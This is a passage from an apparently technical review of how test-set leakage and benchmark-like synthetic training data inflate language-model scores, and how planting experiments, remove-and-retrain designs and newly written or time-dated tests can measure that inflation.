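| ZebraLogic, with ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
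| | Reworded, shuffled and with new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP, with HumanEval | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Reworded, with new solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The three benchmarks produced three different patterns.

#### MuSR

The MuSR questions in this study are murder mysteries. Each is a long story with two suspects. A language model wrote it from a logic tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. To make a duplicate, the researchers had a model write a new story from the same tree. In other versions, they changed one or more branches that don't affect who did it.

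All of these versions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both the seen and unseen halves. Even exact copies gave no real advantage on the seen half, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. The model must have learned something the mysteries have in common.

The flat control score is only weak evidence that the effect was specific to MuSR. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which guessing would give about 24%. A model could become noticeably better at solving mysteries and still find these puzzles too hard.

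The reasoning in the training examples may also have mattered more than the duplication. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries, wrote the step-by-step solutions. In a shorter set of runs, models trained on its solutions scored 85.8% to 87.1%, while models trained on solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which itself scores 84.0%, scored 81.3% to 82.5%. In both cases the trained models scored a little below the model that wrote their solutions, as we would expect if they had learned its way of working through a mystery.

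A run on new mysteries, with new logic trees and the same teacher, would help settle this. If it raised the score by the same 20 points, the cause would be task familiarity and not duplicates of test questions. The study has no such run. Its similar non-duplicates barely changed the score, but they are a poor substitute because Olmo 3's data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. The closest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

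#### ZebraLogic

ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. Training on exact copies raised the score by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, which looks like a mixture of memorization and learning the benchmark.

Reworded puzzles hardly helped. When the researchers also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, for example swapping colours for shapes, the score fell by more than 8 points on both halves. They tentatively suggest that the combined changes moved the puzzles and the teacher's solutions too far from the real test.

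The original model may also be a misleading baseline. Fine-tuning on similar puzzles that were not duplicates, most of them much easier, cut the score by 14 points. Fine-tuning on logic puzzles may therefore lower the score in itself, with duplicates partly offsetting the loss. Every kind of duplicate gave a higher score than the non-duplicates did.

Two other problems make the ZebraLogic results hard to interpret. Olmo 3's training data already included exact copies of about half the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so a model could get better at logic without improving on it.

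#### MBPP

On MBPP, the set of short Python exercises, exact copies produced the clearest case of memorization. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, while the HumanEval score fell by 6.1 points.

Training on reworded exercises raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half of MBPP, 7.2 on the unseen half and 11.7 on HumanEval. This fits the pattern of a wider gain in the table above, so calling all of the MBPP increase "contamination" could dismiss a real improvement in programming.

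One plausible reason the reworded exercises taught more is that Claude wrote new solutions for each one. These had to pass the benchmark's tests, differ from its earlier solutions and include a comment explaining each line of code. Five working solutions to one problem are probably better training data than repeated copies of the same item. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python functions, so some of the planted exercises may also have been near-duplicates of HumanEval problems.

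Chance could account for part of the gain. If we treat the two HumanEval scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5.4 points, so the gain is a little over two standard errors. The unseen gain on MBPP is only about one and a half standard errors.

### A smaller dose in ordinary training data

Nobody fine-tunes a chat model on murder mysteries alone. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which most of the training data was ordinary. They took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained three base models on them for ten epochs. In a second version of the dataset, they replaced 500 examples, or 5%, with four altered versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. In a third version, the 500 replacements were exact copies, four of each. After ten epochs the scores were:

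| Base model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | 5% altered versions | 5% exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The altered versions raised scores on the unseen half by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 percentage points over the clean runs, all statistically significant differences. This is the study's strongest result, because each comparison has a matched clean run and the gain appears in models from two developers. An overlap of this size could easily explain all of a 4-point difference between two datasets on MuSR.

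The Olmo 3 result is the least secure. After five epochs, the clean and altered runs scored about the same on the unseen half, at 57.4% and 56.5%. The later gap appeared partly because the clean model got worse. A developer who kept the better of the two checkpoints for each dataset would have seen the altered run lead by 5 points, not 11. On Qwen3.5, the altered run already led by 12.6 points after five epochs.

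The new control results don't show whether the models learned a wider skill. The TrueDetective score rose modestly for Qwen3 but stayed flat for Olmo 3, which again scored close to guessing. The missing run on new mysteries matters here too, because the altered versions gave the models 500 solved mysteries to practise on, while the clean data gave them none.

#### Whether 5% is realistic

The researchers based the dose on their estimate for MBPP, which was about 4 duplicates of any given problem per 10,000 training examples. But MBPP consists of very common exercises, while MuSR has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

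The rate also looks high when multiplied by the number of test problems. If 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicated each of the 257 problems in the study's version of MBPP, about 10% of the training data would be duplicates, unless many examples matched several problems. That is possible because the study defines duplicates broadly. But the planted mysteries were much closer to the test than many of those matches, since they came from the benchmark's own logic trees. The experiment is best read as showing the effect of a fairly heavy leak.

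Over ten epochs, the model trained on some version of each seen mystery 40 times. Many developers train for only two or three epochs, which would mean 8 to 12 exposures. Olmo 3 showed no gain on either half even after 20.

The effect of overlap also depends on how much other data the model trains on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that scores on the MATH benchmark rose with model size and with the number of copies of the test set in the pretraining data. But *The Contamination Paradox* cites evidence that leaked tests have little or no effect on models that train on an unusually large amount of text for their size. So a developer can't assume the 10-point figure holds for a dataset of 2 million examples, even if the share of duplicates is the same.

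Planting the same amount of overlap that a search has found gives a better estimate of its effect. Suppose a search finds reworded versions of 45 of a benchmark's 500 questions in a synthetic dataset, each appearing twice. The researcher can plant reworded versions of 45 randomly chosen questions, twice each, in a clean dataset of the same size and train for the same number of epochs. If that adds 1 point to the overall score, leakage of this kind probably doesn't explain a 4-point lead. The test is imperfect because the 45 leaked questions may be easier or harder than a random selection.

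#### Why deleting leaked questions isn't enough

A common response to leakage is to drop the leaked questions from the benchmark and compute the score again. The run in which Qwen3.5 trained on exact copies shows why this can fail:

| Way of scoring | MuSR score |
|---|---|
| All 250 questions | 87.5% |
| Only the 125 questions that were not planted | 75.0% |
| All 250, with every planted question counted as wrong | 37.5% |
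| The matched clean model, all 250 questions | 62.8% |

The planted copies added 24.7 points. Dropping the planted questions removes only 12.5 of those points, because training on the copies also raised the score on the half that wasn't planted. The earlier formula for the effect of leakage, f(s − u), underestimates it for the same reason. With half the questions leaked, the formula gives 0.5 × (100 − 75), or 12.5 points, because u, the accuracy on unseen questions, is inflated.

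*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes an "Anti-Hack score" that counts every leaked question as wrong. The score is useful as a pessimistic figure, but here it is 25 points too low, because the clean model could answer most of those questions without any leak.

Reworded leaks are also harder to notice from the scores. Exact copies raised accuracy on the seen half by 23 to 32 points more than on the unseen half, depending on the model, while altered versions raised it by only 3 to 6 points more. A researcher comparing a model's accuracy on the two halves would easily detect the copies but could miss the altered versions, even though, on two of the three models, the altered versions raised accuracy on the unseen half at least as much as the copies did.

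### Synthetic data that imitates a benchmark

A synthetic dataset can also be tailored to a benchmark without containing any of its test questions. For instance, a developer might ask a teacher model for 50,000 word problems "in the style of GSM8K". This practice is nicknamed "benchmaxxing", and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes it from leaks of the test questions.

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, compared the two under controlled conditions, with models of several sizes. They needed a measure that separates a benchmark-specific gain from an improvement in the underlying skill, so they tested each model on the benchmark and on a held-out set that calls for the same capability. Their Inflation Score is the amount by which the added data widens the gap between the two:

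Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out set. The subscript 1 marks the model trained with the added data, and 0 marks the model trained without it. Suppose the added data raises the benchmark score from 50% to 70% and the held-out score from 48% to 56%. The gap between the two scores grows from 2 points to 14, so the Inflation Score is 12. The other 8 points of the benchmark gain are matched by an 8-point gain on the held-out set.

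The same calculation works for the MBPP results, with the seen half as the benchmark and HumanEval as the held-out set. Exact copies give an Inflation Score of 22.7 points. Reworded exercises give −3.0 points, because HumanEval rose more than MBPP did. These figures are illustrative, since nobody chose HumanEval to match MBPP in difficulty. With MuSR as the held-out set, the calculation would be nearly worthless. The model is guessing on MuSR, so its score there can't reflect an improvement, and the whole benchmark gain would count as inflation.

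Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data resembling a benchmark can inflate scores on that benchmark as much as training directly on its test set. Decontamination doesn't prevent this, because the synthetic data may contain no test questions to remove.

They also tested whether the skill carried over to a new setting. Factory-GSM is a rewrite of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the surface context. The baker's question, for example, could become "A plant makes 48 valves and ships three quarters of them. How many valves are left?" The arithmetic is the same, so a model that had learned to solve the original problem should also solve the new version. Models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to how GSM8K's questions usually look.

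This helps explain the MuSR results as well. The unseen mysteries came from the same generator as the planted ones and probably shared much of their style and structure, so a gain on them could come from the kind of shortcut that fails on Factory-GSM. Testing on unseen mysteries can rule out simple memorization, but a test with a different surface form is needed to find out whether the model has learned to reason about suspects in general or only about those in MuSR.

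The two studies tested different kinds of data that resembles a benchmark without duplicating it, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Spiesberger and colleagues used whatever Olmo 3's training data happened to contain, which for MuSR was nothing close and for ZebraLogic was mostly easy puzzles. They found no gain and concluded that similarity of topic alone doesn't raise scores. Thankaraj and colleagues studied synthetic data that was much more like the benchmark. Loosely related text probably does little for a score, while thousands of problems with the same format, length and difficulty as the test can raise it a lot.

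A teacher model generating synthetic data can produce close imitations of a benchmark in any quantity, while a public collection of volunteers' conversations is unlikely to contain many. Even if a search finds no duplicates in either dataset, the model trained on synthetic data may still have an advantage on that benchmark that wouldn't carry over to other tests.

Detecting this kind of data is difficult. Thankaraj and colleagues had more success with gradient similarity than with embeddings. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's parameters, and two texts about different subjects can have similar gradients. Comparing gradients can therefore find training items that prepare a model for a test without sharing its topic. The method was still imperfect, and it requires access to the training data.

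The researchers also audited 46 open-weight models and found similar patterns. However, released models usually have no matched version trained without the suspect data. When an audit shows that a model does suspiciously well on one benchmark, the cause could be leakage or a different mix of skills, and only a matched training run can determine which.

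## Experiments that remove the overlap and retrain

Planting test questions shows the effect a known amount of leakage can have. The most direct way to find out how much of the gap between two existing datasets comes from the overlap they already contain is to delete the matching examples from both, retrain the same base model on each and see how much of the gap remains. This tests the leaked questions in their actual numbers and with their actual responses, so the researcher doesn't have to guess a realistic amount of leakage.

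### The random-deletion control

Deleting examples also makes a dataset smaller, which can lower the score even if none of the deleted examples resembles the test. Each dataset therefore needs a control version, from which the researcher deletes the same number of non-matching examples at random.

These examples should resemble the matches in topic and length. If most of the matches are long solutions to mathematics problems but the control version loses mainly short chat replies, it keeps more mathematics examples and more response tokens than the version without the overlap, so the difference between the two no longer measures leakage alone. A simple remedy is to pair each match with a random non-matching example that has the same subject and a similar response length, and delete that example from the control version.

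In this invented example, a synthetic and a public dataset have 100,000 examples each. A search finds 4,000 matches in the synthetic dataset and 600 in the public one.

| Training data | Synthetic | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Random examples deleted | 69 | 61.5 | 7.5 |
| Overlap deleted | 66 | 61 | 5 |

Deleting the overlap lowers the synthetic dataset's score by 3 points more than deleting random examples does, and the public dataset's score by 0.5 points more. The gap between the two datasets is then 5 points instead of 7.5, so the overlap explains a third of it. Without the random-deletion control, the researcher would compare the 5-point gap with the original 8-point gap and attribute to leakage half a point that came from shrinking the data.

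This estimate is noisier than an ordinary comparison because it depends on four sets of training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and the researcher trains three models on each version, that variation alone gives the 2.5-point change a standard error of 1.7 points. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the change takes six runs per version, or 24 in total. Each control run should delete a different random set.

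### Four science datasets

Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, came close to this design with text-only data. For each training question, they retrieved the five closest benchmark questions and used a judge model to check for paraphrases. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four science datasets, with and without the flagged examples, and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Examples deleted | Score before | Score after |
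|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP-116K | Collected from the web | 19,000 (7%) | 55.31% | 53.68% |
| NaturalReasoning | Written by a Llama model from web sources | 66,000 (6%) | 57.13% | 57.44% |
| Nemotron-Science | Partly from a forum, partly model-written | 164,000 (27%) | 56.60% | 56.15% |
| TextbookReasoning | Extracted from university textbooks | 77,000 (11%) | 58.57% | 58.33% |

The developers of the first three datasets had already filtered them with n-grams, so the judge was flagging what those filters had missed.

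The order of the datasets stayed the same, but some of the gaps changed considerably. NaturalReasoning's lead over SCP-116K grew from 1.8 to 3.8 points. If the change is real, leakage had been hiding about half of the advantage of the dataset with model-written questions. (The two datasets also have different teachers, so the lead isn't evidence about the questions alone.)

Fan and colleagues say the lower scores on three of the datasets confirm that their method found contaminated examples. This inference is reasonable for SCP-116K but weak for the other two, whose scores fell by less than half a point. The number of deleted examples also predicted the effect poorly, since Nemotron-Science lost more than eight times as many as SCP-116K.

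The study had no random-deletion control, but it did include training runs on random subsets, done for another purpose, that help show the effect of dataset size. Cutting the decontaminated NaturalReasoning from 1,079,000 to 436,000 examples left its score at 57.4%, and cutting Nemotron-Science by a similar proportion lowered its score by only 0.1 points, so size probably had little effect on either. Randomly deleting just over half of TextbookReasoning lowered its score by 2.2 points, so losing 11% of its examples to decontamination could easily account for its 0.2-point fall without any leakage. SCP-116K had no random-subset run, but losing 7% of a dataset seems unlikely to lower its score by 1.6 points.

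Chance is harder to rule out, because the scores have no error bars. After the deletion, NaturalReasoning's average on the mathematics tests rose by 1.6 points, although removing test questions from the training data should not make a model better at them. SCP-116K's mathematics average fell by about the same amount, which could also be chance. An average over 14 benchmarks is steadier than one over three, but several runs per dataset would make the SCP-116K result much more convincing.

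### FineVision

Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in models that read both images and text. In *FineVision*, they combined more than 200 public sources into a dataset of 24 million examples and compared it with three earlier open collections. They trained a small model on each dataset and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. They then removed training images that closely matched images from 66 test sets, and retrained on all four datasets.

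| Dataset | Matching images | Fall in score after deletion | FineVision's lead before | FineVision's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 2.8 pp | 10.8 pp | 12.0 pp |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 2.7 pp | 13.8 pp | 14.9 pp |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 3.7 pp | 5.1 pp | 7.2 pp |
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 pp | – | – |

The last column follows from the other figures, assuming the leads and the falls are on the same scale. Deleting the overlap that the search found widened every FineVision lead, so that overlap can't explain why FineVision did better.

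This study has no random-deletion control either, but the researchers deleted only 1% to 3% of the images, and deleting that many at random would probably lower the score by much less than 3 points.

It is less clear that leakage caused the whole fall. The search compared only images, so it counted a training example as a match even if its question about the image was different. It also wrongly matched charts that shared a template but showed different numbers, and missed some matching hand drawings. Wiedmann and colleagues did not treat a match as proof of contamination, and released FineVision with the matching images still in it.

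### phi-1 and the unmatched part of a benchmark

The method goes back at least to phi-1, Microsoft's small programming model. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it on about 880,000 Python exercises written by GPT-3.5, which raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. To test whether resemblance to the benchmark explained the rise, they deleted exercises that were close to a HumanEval problem in both embedding and program structure, then retrained the model. They did this with four increasingly broad definitions of a match, deleting between 42,500 exercises (5%) and 354,000 (40%).

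With the broadest definition of overlap, the retrained model scored 45.1%, 5.5 points below the model fine-tuned on all the exercises. It therefore kept about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning after every exercise that even vaguely resembled the test was removed. Some of the fall could be due to the smaller dataset, since there was no control that deleted exercises at random. But size was probably not the main cause, because a narrower definition, which deleted fewer exercises, also gave 45.1%.

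Gunasekar and colleagues emphasize the comparison with StarCoder more, a much larger model that scored 41.5%. They write that phi-1 still outperformed it "by a large margin" after the deletion. That margin was six of HumanEval's 164 problems, down from 15 before the deletion. StarCoder is also a poor baseline for judging the exercises because it differs from phi-1 in far more than its fine-tuning data.

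The StarCoder scores are more useful for testing the cheaper method of dropping the matched questions and rescoring the existing models. These are the results with the narrowest definition of a match:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without a match | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

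Retraining phi-1 without the matching training examples left its overall score unchanged, and the retrained model still led StarCoder by 17 points on the matched problems. Without retraining, someone might have concluded that leakage explained phi-1's entire lead, because the original model scored slightly below StarCoder on the unmatched problems.

Dropping the matched questions from the test without retraining is misleading here because the matched problems are easier. StarCoder never trained on these exercises, yet its solve rate was twice as high on the matched problems as on the unmatched ones. Simple, common tasks are more likely to appear in any large set of exercises, as with the easier CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's data. The remaining questions make a harder test, which may understate the benefit of good data for a small model that can solve few of them. The same test would exaggerate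 the lead of a dataset that mainly helps with hard problems.

A researcher who can't retrain can reduce this bias by using a third model to estimate each question's difficulty, then weighting the unmatched questions so that their mix of difficulty resembles the full benchmark's. Both models should also be tested on the same questions, which means dropping any question that has a match in either dataset. Neither step helps if leakage has raised scores on the unmatched questions too, as it did in the MuSR experiments. The method can't work on a benchmark like MBPP, where Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for every problem.

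The phi-1 results also show how much chance can matter on a small benchmark. After the deletion, the retrained model solved five fewer matched problems and five more unmatched ones. There is no obvious reason why removing exercises that resemble the matched problems would make the model better at the unmatched ones, so a change of five problems may well be noise.

### A gain that survives deletion

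Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used both methods in a pretraining experiment. They selected web documents whose word frequencies resembled those of seven benchmarks and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on them from scratch. It scored 4.13 points higher on those benchmarks than a model trained on randomly selected documents.

To check for leakage, they deleted every document that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, which came to 0.13% of the 630 million available. They then reran both selections on the remaining documents, keeping as many as before. This is a good alternative to a random-deletion control when spare data exists, because the training sets don't shrink. The lead was 3.40 points after retraining, and 4.16 points when they rescored the original models without the matched test questions.

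The fall of 0.7 points is weak evidence of leakage. Most of it came from the model trained on random documents, which scored higher after the deletion (58.8%, up from 58.3%), and scores in this experiment varied by about that much between training runs.

Kim and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain the gain. That is convincing for copied text, but a 13-gram search would miss reworded questions.

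Ruling out leakage also doesn't show that the selected documents are better in general. On four benchmarks that the selection did not target, the two original models scored 47.1% and 46.0%, a gap that could be chance variation between training runs. A remove-and-retrain experiment therefore needs a control benchmark as well as a control deletion.

### Missed matches and lost practice

Deletion removes only the overlap that the search found. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes a removal step that will not find paraphrased or translated test questions. If most of a synthetic dataset's overlap is reworded, retraining after such a filter would leave the gap nearly unchanged and wrongly suggest that leakage had no effect.

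A judge model does better but still misses some contaminated examples. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports tests of one on contamination that NVIDIA's developers had created themselves. The judge caught 87.5% of the contaminated examples in one test and 79.1% in another, with only one false alarm. On the real data, the developers removed 20,671 examples, which made up only about 0.09% of the post-training data but matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked.

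If a test question has five duplicates in the training data, and the search for duplicates finds each with a probability of 80%, at least one survives 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The retrained model would then still see some version of most such questions, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of leakage.

Deleting too much causes the opposite error, which is overestimating leakage. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) warns that overly aggressive filtering can make models generalize less well. In the planting experiments, for example, reworded MBPP exercises also raised HumanEval scores, so a filter strict enough to remove them might remove useful programming practice. Part of the drop in MBPP score after retraining would then come from lost skill rather than removed leakage.

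If the model trained without the overlap does worse on the control benchmark than the model trained without random examples, some of the deleted examples were probably teaching a wider skill. Running the experiment twice also helps, once deleting only close copies and rewordings and once deleting every problem that shares a solution method with a test question. In the invented example, the gap might fall from 7.5 points to 6 with the narrow definition and to 5 with the broad one. The researcher could then attribute 1.5 points to close copies and rewordings, while the other point would count as leakage only if practising the same method does.

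## New and rewritten tests

Deleting the overlap and retraining works only as well as the search that found the overlap, while a new test doesn't need a search. If a dataset made the model more capable, the model should also do better on questions that could not have been in the dataset or in the training data of the teacher or base model. If the gain came from leaked questions, most of it should disappear on these new ones.

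### Three dates

A test question can reach a fine-tuned model through the base model, the teacher or the dataset, and each has a different date after which new questions can't get in. The base model and the teacher can't have trained on a question that appeared after their cutoffs, the dates at which their developers stopped collecting training text. The dataset can't contain a question that appeared after its release, but its builders could have collected questions as prompts until then.

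Suppose the base model's cutoff is December 2024, the teacher's is July 2025, and the dataset came out in March 2026:

| When the question appeared | Could the base model have seen it? | Could the teacher have seen it? | Could the dataset contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| November 2025 | No | No | Yes, as a collected prompt |
| June 2026 | No | No | No |

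The April 2025 questions are newer than the base model, but the teacher may have memorized them and passed them on through the synthetic data.

A test used to compare two datasets has to be newer than both datasets and their teacher models. A contest from 2025 can't have leaked into the original FLAN data, which dates from 2021, but it could be in a synthetic dataset from 2026. Any leakage would then favour the synthetic dataset.

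When a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's release date, which is safer because it is always later than the cutoff.

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

The best-known new version of an old benchmark is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8K, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's.

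The researchers put a lot of work into matching the difficulty, because a harder test would lower every model's score with or without leakage. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and then checked the result in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were probably no harder.
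- Two models with training data from before GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. This is weak evidence, because models that old can solve very few of the problems.

The most affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but the model had clearly learned some arithmetic.

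Drops of 6 or 8 points are too large to be due to chance. For a model that scores around 70%, the standard error of the drop is about 1.8 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise.

Leakage may not explain all of the larger drops either. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops was not unusually likely to generate the questions. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of its reasoning, and the researchers suspect this feedback passed on GSM8K's solutions without its questions. They also point out that developers can inflate a score by collecting data that resembles a benchmark, or by choosing the checkpoint that does best on it. A drop on new questions therefore shows that part of a score doesn't carry over, but it doesn't identify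 the cause.

GSM1k is no longer a new test. The researchers kept it private at first and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used the GSM1k problems, was no longer in use by January 2025, with a top score of 96.6%. The questions are now public on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page, so a dataset built in 2026 could contain them.

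### Tests that add new questions over time

Programming and mathematics contests produce new questions every year, and the organisers have already checked them. By May 2024, *LiveCodeBench* had 511 problems from three contest websites, the oldest from May 2023. Each problem has a date, so a researcher can score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, one of the sites, but almost none of the problems from September, around the time of the model's release. The monthly scores are noisy because there were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month. But Jain and colleagues found no comparable fall for GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3, which suggests that the problems had not suddenly become harder.

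This leak happened during pretraining, so an instruction dataset might look better on the older problems just because it brought out memorized solutions.

Jain and colleagues also compared scores on their easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks. Base models and commercial models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy problems. The researchers suggest that such models overfit to HumanEval, perhaps because their fine-tuning data lacked variety. Such overfitting could happen without leaked questions, since practice on short Python functions would help more with HumanEval than with contest problems.

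A test that adds new questions still goes out of date if researchers keep using the same version. *USA* (2026), a September study of how to train language agents, uses version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Only the last four months of problems come after the December 2024 cutoff of the base model in the earlier example, and none come after the teacher's July 2025 cutoff. Li and colleagues also found copies of the previous version's questions in several popular training datasets.

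#### Mathematics contests

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models within hours or days of a mathematics contest, before developers are likely to have trained on the problems. They also use the 2025 contests to check for leakage of earlier ones. To allow for changes in difficulty, they match the AIME scores that put human contestants at the same percentile in 2024 and 2025, then use this relationship to predict what each model should have scored on the 2024 contest, given its 2025 score.

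Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than predicted, and one early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. This makes leakage a likely explanation, although the method assumes that contestants were equally strong in both years and that changes that make a contest harder for people also make it harder for models.

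New contests can also reuse old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found that versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem were already online. They say these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. But in a contest this small, even one or two reused problems could decide a close comparison between datasets. A researcher should search for earlier versions of every new question and report scores with and without the questions that have matches.

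The small number of questions is harder to fix. A 4 pp lead on one 30-question contest is well within the standard error of about 8 pp calculated earlier. Combining the four answer-only contests in *MathArena* gives 130 questions and lowers the standard error to about 4 pp, still too large to confirm the lead.

#### When a newer test is also flawed

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects, came out in August 2024 and became a standard test of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring progress, because models had trained on some of its problems and solutions and many of its automatic checks rejected correct answers. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found faulty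 checks in at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark).

The two faults can make each other worse. If a check accepts only solutions that closely resemble the original fix, a model that has memorized the fix may pass while a model that finds another correct solution fails. Leakage could then raise scores more on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. A lower score on a new test may therefore come from bad questions, so researchers need to check the answers and grading before attributing the drop to leakage.

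### Reworded and renumbered questions

Changing old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) uses a version of GPT-3 to paraphrase each question and to translate it into other languages and back. The same model filters out versions whose meaning has changed, and the method keeps the remaining version least similar to the original.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions from a range of benchmarks for about 40 epochs. They then compared its scores on the original and reworded questions with the score of a model trained on other questions from the same benchmark. The results varied widely:

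| Benchmark | Leaked model, original questions | Leaked model, reworded questions | Clean model, original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 99.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 54.0% | 51.3% | 31.7% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 99.3% | 67.9% | 80.5% |

Rewording removed nearly all the inflation on MNLI and very little on AG News. On RTE, it lowered the leaked model's score to well below the clean model's. One possible reason is that some paraphrases may have changed the correct answer, since a single word can determine whether one text implies another. The design also omits the clean model's score on the reworded questions, so there is no way to tell how much harder the rewording made the test.

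In another experiment, the researchers imitated leakage by putting the test question and its answer in GPT-3's prompt. On GSM8K, the model scored 64.3% when asked the same question, 50.7% when asked a reworded version, and 12.3% when the prompt contained a different question. Rewording removed only about a quarter of the inflation. A paraphrased arithmetic problem usually has the same answer, so a model that recognises the problem can repeat the answer.

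Changing the numbers prevents this. The question about the baker might become "A baker makes 60 rolls and sells two thirds of them. How many rolls are left?" A model that has memorized "12" will now get it wrong, because the answer is 20. But a model that learned the method from a leaked solution will still get it right. Balunovic and colleagues make the same objection to altered problems in general, because the reasoning they require stays the same. (Factory-GSM, the factory version of GSM8K, changes the setting for a similar purpose and has the same limit.)

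Higher scores after rewording are also hard to interpret. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models delete parts of 100 questions, rewrite them and add irrelevant details. When they combined several altered versions of each question, some models did better than with a faithful copy. Song and colleagues think the fragments may have helped the models recall the original questions. That is speculative, because several versions may give a model more useful information than one, and with only 100 questions the improvement could be due to chance.

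### Comparing a drop with other models' drops

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, address the problem of difficulty by looking at how other models' scores change between the two tests. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a new version of the benchmark. It can consist of reworded questions, newly generated questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill.
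2. Test a set of reference models on both versions. The researchers used 20 models from well-known developers and an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Match the reference scores by rank, so that the best score on the new version corresponds to the best on the original, and so on. Then fit a smooth curve H that converts a score on the new version into an expected score on the original.
4. Calculate how far the model under test exceeds the expected score.
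5. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and reference models to see how much the result could vary by chance.

If S is the model's score on the original and S′ its score on the new version, the excess is

δ = S − H(S′)

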